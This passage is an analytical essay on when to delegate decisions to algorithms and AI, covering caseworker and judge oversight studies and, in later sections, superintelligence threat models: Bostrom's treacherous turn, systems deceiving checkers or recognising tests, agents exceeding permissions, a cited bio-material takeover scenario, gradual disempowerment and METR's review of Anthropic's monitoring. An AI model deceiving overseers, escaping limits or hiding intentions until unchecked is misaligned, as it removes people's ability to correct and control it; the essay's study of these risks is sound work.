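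Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.53. Only 171 of the results could also be compared with the AI alone, and in those the combination fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. That shortfall is somewhat larger than in the earlier analysis, which shares almost no studies with this one. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, but the agreement between the two analyses makes the main result believable.

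Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task than when both attempted all of it. This comparison is exploratory, and studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. But it suggests that an agency should hesitate before asking a caseworker to redo the program's calculation. The caseworker could instead phone the claimant, which the program may be unable to do.

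These averages usually treat all errors as equally bad, which makes them an imperfect test of a safety check. Suppose a reviewer delays 100 correct benefit payments by a week each, but stops one wrongful cancellation that would have cost someone ten years of payments. The reviewer has made 100 mistakes to prevent one, so accuracy has fallen, but claimants have gone without payments for 100 weeks in total instead of 520.

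### What caseworkers do with recommendations

Studies of working officials give less reason to fear blind obedience to algorithms than laboratory studies do. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score.

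An official's independent judgement is only useful if it improves the decision, and in Sweden it apparently did not. The national employment service uses an algorithm to predict who will struggle to find work, and recommends support programmes for those at highest risk. Caseworkers can overrule it. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used 2022 data to compare their decisions with what would have happened if they had always followed the algorithm.

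This comparison is difficult because nobody can observe whether a person who joined a programme would have found a job without it. Rambjer used the booking system, which assigned jobseekers to caseworkers roughly at random, so differences between caseworkers' results were unlikely to come from differences between their clients. If a caseworker is good at identifying the people who need help, those left to search alone should mostly find work. The employment rate among people left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Caseworkers who departed from the recommendations more often also had worse overall employment results.

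Some caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims. When they overruled a recommendation because they thought someone would find work easily, their predictions were better than chance. The algorithm also recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers partly corrected this apparent error by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes, but employment then fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

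Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report a Swiss experiment from 2013 and 2014 with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers. An algorithm predicted how long each person would be unemployed, and the caseworker saw the prediction in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The employment service wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but the caseworkers used the predictions to give more help to people with good prospects.

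Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting themselves. If the algorithm predicts that someone will find work quickly and they don't, a supervisor may blame the caseworker, but the caseworker doesn't have to justify a long spell of unemployment that the algorithm predicted. The experiment does not prove this motive, but caseworkers who saw no predictions did not favour the easy cases. Arni and Körtner also cite research on American judges, who followed an algorithm's bail recommendations partly because this shielded them from blame if a defendant reoffended.

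Reviewers' habits can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their old habits. A trial in the first few months of a new system may therefore be a poor guide to how people will use it after a few years.

### What can a reviewer see in a second?

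In 2023 ProPublica obtained internal documents from the American health insurer Cigna showing that its doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and passed the mismatches to a doctor to sign in batches. Cigna replied that the program was meant to speed up payment for common procedures, and that it did not stop anyone from getting care because the patients had already been treated.

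At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. The doctors could have read some files properly, but not many. If they had signed 99 of every 100 denials instantly, they would have had two minutes for the remaining one. The two months of review took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a case, it would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors, and paying them would have used up much of the program's savings.

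The evidence about Lavender, the Israeli system described earlier, is less clear. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in The Washington Post, think the accounts of officers approving strikes within seconds were probably wrong. They think the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept better explains how the military used the system. If that is right, giving each officer more time would have helped less than one might expect, because an officer can study a file for an hour and still approve a doubtful target if the rules permit strikes on that much evidence.

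Giving reviewers more time does not always reduce automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier experiments found conflicting effects of time pressure, which may depend on the task. But people in those experiments had a chance to look at the evidence, whereas a doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

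Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can supervise algorithms effectively, although most of the evidence suggests they can't. The requirement then creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have to reject as too unreliable, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When the person misses one, the agency and the supplier can blame that person instead of the system.

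Green has since also pointed to workload. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes a remark to the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this means the agency keeps E, the principal's effort to become informed, low and then treats its formal authority as proof of control.

One reply is that the claim about human ability is too sweeping. Cadets resisted wrong advice better than other young adults, people who knew birds well greatly improved on the AI, and child welfare workers in Colorado did not simply follow their algorithm. Green could answer that the Swedish caseworkers didn't simply follow theirs either, and made the results worse. The evidence suggests that some people can supervise some systems, but that an agency can't know in advance whether its own staff can supervise its system.

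Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to examine and approve the plan. The argument is strongest against agencies that offer a reviewer in place of such evidence. Green doesn't want to abolish human review, and removing the reviewer could make things worse. MiDAS made far fewer false accusations when staff took part, though still a terrible number.

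An agency could collect the evidence without much difficulty by mixing 200 files with known errors in with the real ones and counting how many its caseworkers catch. If they catch 150, its review stops about 75% of errors, give or take six percentage points. The approval rate is much less informative. If 2% of a program's recommendations are wrong, a caseworker who catches three quarters of the errors and makes no others will approve 98.5% of recommendations, and one who reads nothing will approve 100%. A manager could easily conclude from those figures that both caseworkers review equally well.

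### When review works

Reviewers are most likely to catch errors if they have independent information, enough time, relevant expertise and the power to reject the program's decision without fear. Independent information may be the most neglected of these. If a hospital visit is missing from the file a program uses to assess a claimant, a caseworker who sees only that file will miss it too, however careful they are. Robodebt's predecessor worked better because officers could ask the employer when someone had earned the money.

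Independent judgement helps for a similar reason. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because the doctors and the models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. The doctors had reached their diagnoses without seeing the AI's. An agency can preserve some of this independence by asking caseworkers to record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, but this takes about as much work as deciding the case without AI.

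Time and expertise cost money, so agencies are always tempted to save on them. If the 200 caseworkers in the welfare example each work 1,600 hours a year, they have more than three hours for each of the 100,000 files. If the agency keeps only 40 and asks them to approve everything, they have about 38 minutes per file. That may be enough for a simple file, but not for one that requires a call to a hospital. The remaining caseworkers also need to keep deciding some cases themselves, or their expertise may fade.

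The power to refuse has to include stopping the decision from taking effect. A caseworker who can only comment on a cancelled payment is a weak check. Refusing should also be no harder than approving. Swedish caseworkers had to record a reason when they departed from a recommendation for a particular programme. Requiring a reason helps explain why caseworkers disagree, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. An agency could avoid this by asking for a reason in both cases.

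Fear of blame can silence even a reviewer who has noticed the error. Suppose a caseworker thinks a recommendation has probability p of being wrong. If they overrule it and turn out to be mistaken, they get all the blame. If they approve it and it turns out to be wrong, most people blame the software, and the caseworker gets only a fraction k of the blame. A caseworker who wants to avoid blame will overrule the program only if

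p × k > 1 − p

When k is 1, the caseworker overrules any recommendation that seems more likely wrong than right. When k is 0.1, the caseworker overrules it only if at least 91% sure that the program is wrong. A caseworker who is between 50% and 91% sure therefore believes that the claimant should keep the money but signs the cancellation anyway. More training or a clearer screen would not change this, but managers could change it by treating a wrong approval as seriously as a wrong refusal.

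## Does the argument survive superintelligence?

The argument about mediocre AI assumes that a system holds roughly the authority people have given it, so they can reduce the danger by giving it less. But a sufficiently capable system might gain more authority by persuading an official to extend its powers, deceiving the people who check its work, or breaking into computers that nobody had connected it to. If a superintelligence could do this reliably, its authority would depend much more on its capability than on what people had meant to grant it.

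Existing agents have exceeded their permissions, though a volunteer maintainer recognised one agent's malicious code and refused it. People might fail to detect or stop such behaviour in a system much more capable than they are.

### Authority that a system takes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system might seek money, computers and protection from shutdown whatever its final goal was. Bostrom counted hacking and social manipulation among the skills that could get it these things. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak system whose aims conflict with its owners' aims behaves well to avoid being shut down, then stops once they can no longer control it. Its good record would not show what it would do with more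 authority.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable agents that plan strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
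| Agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that merely look good enough to use | 40% |
| Some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Limits on authority matter most at the fifth step, when some agents are already seeking power and people are trying to contain them. If good checks reduced the probability of that step from 40% to 10%, the total would fall to 1.3%. If a superintelligence always won, that probability would be 100% and the total about 13%. Disagreement about whether limits would hold can therefore change the estimate tenfold. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that Carlsmith's argument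 is conditional and does not imply that every capable AI must seek power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people would certainly lose to a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that we can predict the result without predicting the method, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess program without knowing which moves it will make. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, quotes one method Yudkowsky has suggested. In it, an AI system orders custom-made biological material by email and gets someone who does not know they are dealing with an AI to mix it, which starts the production of lethal microscopic machines.

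That system holds no office and has no special permissions, so it has no formal authority to take away. It uses an internet connection, which society allows almost everyone to have, to do things any customer can do, such as placing an order and paying a stranger.

The essay doubts that the chess analogy extends this far. People know the laws of physics and a fair amount about how societies work, so a superintelligence's plan might surprise them in its details, but it would still need computers, money, and people or robots to carry it out. Its surroundings matter too, since a data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could not do much. But the essay argues that a system could be very dangerous without any exotic technology, even if it were no more persuasive than a skilled con artist. It would only need to work much faster than people, remember everything and plan better, in a world where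 people routinely deal with strangers online. The objection therefore remains serious for someone who finds the microscopic machines absurd.

### Does capability turn into power?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They divide the feared loss of human control into two steps. Greater capability first gives AI systems more power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment, and that power then leads to the loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by controlling what AI systems can reach, which is close to Marcus's emphasis on access. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent that step, so they try to give AI systems good aims instead.

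Their confidence depends partly on comparing AI with people who use AI, and they think those people will keep up with it in most fields. They made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events, and that it would not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Recent results weaken the forecasting prediction. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025. On persuasion, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to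 donation experiments because people often give to charity willingly. A more relevant experiment would test whether an AI system can persuade a network administrator to hand over a password they know they must protect.

People with AI assistance are also less reassuring as guards if the AI does most of the thinking. After proving the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Others could still check the proof by computer, but they could not check a superintelligence's advice on running a power grid that way.

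Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no organisation would give an AI system important decisions until it had proved reliable at less important ones. If a robot were told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything more important. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a direct answer to this, since a deceptive system would buy the paper clips and behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it. They point out that developers can inspect a system's internal workings, which nobody can do with a human conspirator. Their expectation is another forecast, because it requires detection to improve at least as fast as deception.

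Their argument also assumes that organisations are careful about giving AI systems more authority. But Robodebt's managers expanded it rapidly even though its trials had shown that most people did not respond. And Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where a mistake about how much authority to grant could be hardest to survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main defence is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In Yudkowsky's example, the company that receives the order could screen it for dangerous sequences, which would work equally well against a terrorist. This kind of defence does not need a correct forecast of what AI will be able to do, but some of the measures they favour do. Releasing powerful models openly would stop a few companies from controlling them and help defenders find weaknesses, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that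 it might also make a superintelligence harder to control.

### Would a genius take over?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether intelligence brings power as readily as the objection assumes. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of the difference comes from societies' accumulated knowledge and people's ability to cooperate. How much a person can use these depends on whether others employ, pay or listen to them. Grace expects the same to be true of AI systems, and people may choose to give them little knowledge or cooperation.

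Individual brilliance adds less than one might think, even within a modern society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Ability did have a large effect among European monarchs, but they had inherited their power, and Grace is writing about how someone gets it.

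Grace also applies the argument to corporations. They can do things no individual can, they pursue goals that partly conflict with everyone else's, and they seek power, but most people do not expect them to destroy humanity. One possible explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or resign. An organisation made up of AI agents would lack that protection.

How reassuring these comparisons are depends on how much AI there is. An AI system slightly cleverer than von Neumann might achieve little alone, but a developer can run many copies of it, and the copies may coordinate better than people do. Grace accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could take over. She expects it to matter what share of the world's thinking AI systems do and how much of that thinking they direct towards their own goals, and she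 treats both as open empirical questions.

One of Grace's reassuring possibilities was that customers would mostly want AI that turned an input into an output, as the language and image models of 2022 did, and that few systems would try to achieve goals. This has not come true, because companies now sell agents that pursue tasks for hours. Another possibility is that AI systems stay weak, even if they are very clever, because they have no property or votes and little influence on anyone's decisions. That requires people to keep withholding authority from systems that are good at their jobs.

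### Handing over authority step by step

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people may not withhold authority from AI. Institutions have served human interests partly because they needed humans. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, an institution loses less by ignoring them. A government that gets most of its revenue from highly automated companies would have less reason to keep its citizens content, much like a government funded by oil.

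Competition could bring this about without anyone choosing it. Suppose two groups of lenders start with half the market each. One keeps people in charge of decisions about loans, while the other gives those decisions to AI and grows 10% a year relative to the first. The share left to the first group after t years is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + 1.1ᵗ)

It falls to 28% after ten years and 13% after twenty. No government or voter in this example has decided that AI should control credit, and each lender that switches can truthfully say it had to keep up.

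The process could begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the human team members let the AI shape the values behind their work, and the teams still outperform everyone else, important work will drift away from what people value even though a person's name is on it. Those team members would resemble the managers who keep the right to sign but depend on software to choose their options.

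Gradual disempowerment complicates the claim that authority and checks matter more than capability, because AI systems would gain authority partly through their capability.

But competition does not always reward companies for handing decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Crashes are easy to see and to blame on the company responsible. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm the recommendation algorithms do, and companies had little commercial reason to fix them. In the lending example, a lender would lose money if its AI made loans nobody repaid, but would hardly notice if the AI wrongly refused people who could have repaid. Companies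 can therefore give authority to mediocre systems too, when the errors harm people who are not their customers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. Wars, financial crises and political opposition could interrupt that progress. Opposition is already visible in the United States, where Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, said in November 2026 that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

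Delegation also has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. Anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain how all of these would stop working. Slow delegation gives people more chances to notice and reverse it than a sudden takeover would, but each step makes reversal harder, and there may be no step at which it is obviously time to stop.

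### Should people hand over decisions willingly?

AI companies argued openly about this in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer, they argue, it makes sense for people to drive much less. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

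Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says there is a "silent consensus" among people who work on AI safety that a handover will happen, though he adds that not all of them welcome it.

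Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* as saying AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that performs a task such as driving a car.

That distinction is sound, but the example of cars supports the distinction better than it supports a handover of authority. A company's cars may drive more safely than any human while a regulator keeps the power to take them off the road, as one did with Cruise's cars. Safety statistics are a reason to let the cars drive, not to abolish the regulator. The line is harder to draw for other decisions. An AI system that sets hospital budgets, schedules surgery and recommends which treatments to fund is performing three tasks that together come close to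 governing health care.

### Why did METR think the risk was low?

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic made this argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It first claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Its later claims concerned the models' behaviour and Anthropic's safeguards.

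Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the success of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

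This is evidence against the strong claim about authority. Anthropic's models already had extensive access inside the company, and the checks on them were imperfect. If METR is right, the main reason this didn't lead to a catastrophe is that the models were unable to exploit it. More capable models with the same access and checks would have been more dangerous.

The review is fairly weak evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it asked only for minor changes. The review also concerns catastrophe rather than harm in general. Limited capability did not protect the people accused through Robodebt and MiDAS, and may have made things worse for them. The strong claim could therefore be right about ordinary institutional harm but wrong about takeover.

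Limited capability is not a lasting protection either. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR again found that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code by September, and Amodei said there might need to be limits on AI improving itself.

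### Limiting capability itself

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a more general limit on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on how capable their systems may become, and to put safeguards in place before each increase. Companies would need a common measure of capability. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity.

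Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model that typically gives the correct fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and better predictions bring the perplexity closer to 1. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%. So a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do.

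Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that the measure has serious faults. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. Perplexity also describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of its development, and doesn't reflect what the model learns afterwards. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would work harder on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and Kaplan warned that this might be more dangerous. Altman and Brockman's essay named no outside body to verify compliance, and Kaplan raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

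Kaplan objects more to how the limit is measured than to the idea of having one. Kapoor and Narayanan object to the idea itself in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which is about government restrictions on releasing models. Nuclear controls work to some extent because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A restriction that gains a few months is useful if society uses them to strengthen its defences. But if the restriction is the only defence, one cheaper training method could defeat it.

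Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many public bodies to act competently at the same time, and that the US government has done little so far. A limit on capability needs agreement from a handful of companies, which makes it easier to start but also easier to break.

### When is each kind of limit enough?

A limit on capability and a limit on authority can substitute for each other when a system cannot take authority for itself. The welfare agency in the earlier example could reduce harm by the same amount by improving its program or by letting it decide fewer cases. The calculation changes if the system has some chance of escaping its limits:

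expected harm = (1 − q) × G + q × T

G is the harm the system does through errors within the authority people granted it, q is the probability that it takes more authority, and T is the harm it would do after taking it. Suppose G is 100 and T is a million, in any unit.

| Chance of taking authority (q) | Expected harm | Expected harm if owners halve G |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 110 | 60 |
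| 1 in 100 | 10,099 | 10,050 |

In the first two rows, granting the system less authority removes nearly half the harm. In the last row it removes only about half of one per cent, because almost all the danger comes from q. The table holds q fixed when the owners grant less authority, but in practice q may fall, since a system with no internet connection and no passwords has fewer ways to escape. So withdrawing access can still be worthwhile for a system that might try to escape, even when narrowing its official duties is not.

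Limits on capability cannot replace limits on the authority given to simple systems. Any capability limit that AI companies are now discussing is far above what Robodebt, MiDAS, Horizon and MCAS could do, so it would have allowed all four. Such a limit also wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because companies and governments could keep handing decisions to the models they already have.

For systems between these extremes, the two kinds of limit support each other, because checks are more reliable against a less capable system and a pause in capability gives people time to build better checks. Pachocki's proposal combines the two, since companies would not pass the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. But nobody knows how capable a system must be before q becomes dangerous. Testing may not reveal this, because a system able to get around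 its limits might also recognise the test and stay within them until it was over.

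## When is it better to let a fallible system decide?

If an institution withholds authority from software, its officials have to make the decisions, and they make mistakes too. A program that is wrong in 1% of cases would make fewer errors than officials who are wrong in 3%, even if a 1% error rate sounds alarming on its own. Many institutions have never counted their officials' errors, so refusing to delegate can look safer than it is.

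American food assistance, which about 36 million people receive, shows how large those errors can be. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, and that most of the errors were unintentional.

Language models have become good at the calculations involved. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how accurately they work out taxes and benefits for 100 American households. In the September results, the best model, GPT-6 Sol, exactly matched PolicyEngine's figures 95% of the time, for less than three cents a household.

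The two figures don't show that the model makes half as many mistakes as a benefits office, because one measures money and the other counts answers. The benchmark also supplies the facts about each household, whereas an office has to find out who lives at an address and what they earn.

The payment error rate also leaves out people whom an office wrongly turns away. Under a new law, most states with error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits. Some states have bought AI that flags doubtful cases. States could also demand more documents from everyone, which might lower the error rate while leaving more eligible people without food aid.

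Governments have long accepted that they must rely on fallible experts. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares delegating to AI systems with the US Congress delegating technical decisions to agencies. The agencies know more than Congress does, but they sometimes drift from the purposes it gave them. To do their work itself, however, Congress would have to change so much that it would no longer function as a representative legislature.

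### Judges against algorithms

The best-known comparison of officials with an algorithm concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to make the same prediction.

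Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the algorithm's decisions can't be compared directly with the judges'. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one releases 80%. The researchers can take the people the lenient judge released, whose later behaviour is on record, and let the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail until only 80% of that judge's defendants remain free. They can then compare the crime committed by those still free with the crime committed by the people the strict judge released.

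In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though violent crime fell as well.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this study and the research that followed it. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to jail low-risk people accused of something serious. Strict judges jailed additional people at every level of risk, not just among the riskiest defendants.

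The judges' inconsistency was part of the problem. An algorithm that predicted what the judges would decide, rather than what the defendants would do, also reduced crime more than the judges did. It had learned their general habits without their variation from case to case. Mullainathan, one of the study's economists, has since written with a co-author that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

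A later analysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan used weaker assumptions about the judges' goals. It found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide where judges made those mistakes improved outcomes, but letting it decide every case was better only on some views of how to weigh crime against jail.

All of these results come from simulations. The first randomised trial in a real court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between releasing people on a signature and requiring a cash deposit. In a randomly chosen part of the cases, the judge received a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system based on age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analyses the trial.

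The judge agreed with the score's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still rejected it in roughly 30% of cases. The decisions became no more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the score would have done worse than the judge if it had made the decisions itself, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

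The New York and Wisconsin results are compatible because they concern different algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues used machine learning to build the New York algorithm from a very large set of local cases. Most courts use much cruder tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six such tools, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at telling risky defendants from safe ones. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.7 means the tool ranks a person who will reoffend above one who won't 70% of the time. An agency that cites the New York study to justify buying a points system is relying on evidence about a different kind of tool.

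Some judges are much better than others at knowing when to overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, about six of the 62 judges studied, beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

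If the court could identify those six judges in advance, it would get the best results by letting only them override the algorithm. Giving the other 56 the final decision made the results worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude more generally that comparisons of judges and algorithms give mixed results, and that introducing algorithms has so far changed real decisions only modestly. This evidence does not justify a general preference for either people or software.

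### Rare faults and how long they last

Comparisons like these measure how well a system normally performs, but software can also fail suddenly and in every case at once, which officials rarely do.

An agency makes 20,000 decisions a week, or 1,040,000 a year. Its officers get 3% wrong. A program would normally get 1% wrong, but each year there is a 5% chance that a fault, perhaps from a bad update, will raise its error rate to 40% until somebody stops it. In this simplified example, a fault always begins on the first day of the year.

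| Who decides | Expected errors a year | Errors in a year with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 31,200 | – |
| Software, fault stopped after 4 weeks | 11,960 | 41,600 |
| Software, fault stopped after 52 weeks | 30,680 | 416,000 |

A fault adds 39% of 20,000, or 7,800, errors a week. If it lasts w weeks, the expected number of errors in a year is

10,400 + 0.05 × 7,800 × w = 10,400 + 390w

If the agency stops faults within four weeks, keeping the officers in charge leads to more than 19,000 additional errors a year. The people affected will probably never know that a program would have got their case right. If faults last a year, the software is barely better than the officers on average, and one year in twenty is catastrophic.

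The software and the officers would average the same number of errors if each fault lasted just over 53 weeks. Robodebt ran at full scale for about three years. If every fault in this example lasted that long, the software would average roughly 71,000 errors a year, more than twice as many as the officers.

Nobody would know that the chance of a fault was 5%, because the agency could run the program for ten years and still have a 60% chance of never seeing one. Not knowing is much less dangerous if the agency detects faults quickly. If it stops them within four weeks, the software makes fewer errors than the officers unless faults occur in more than two years out of three. But if faults last all year, the software loses this advantage when the chance of one is even slightly above 5%.

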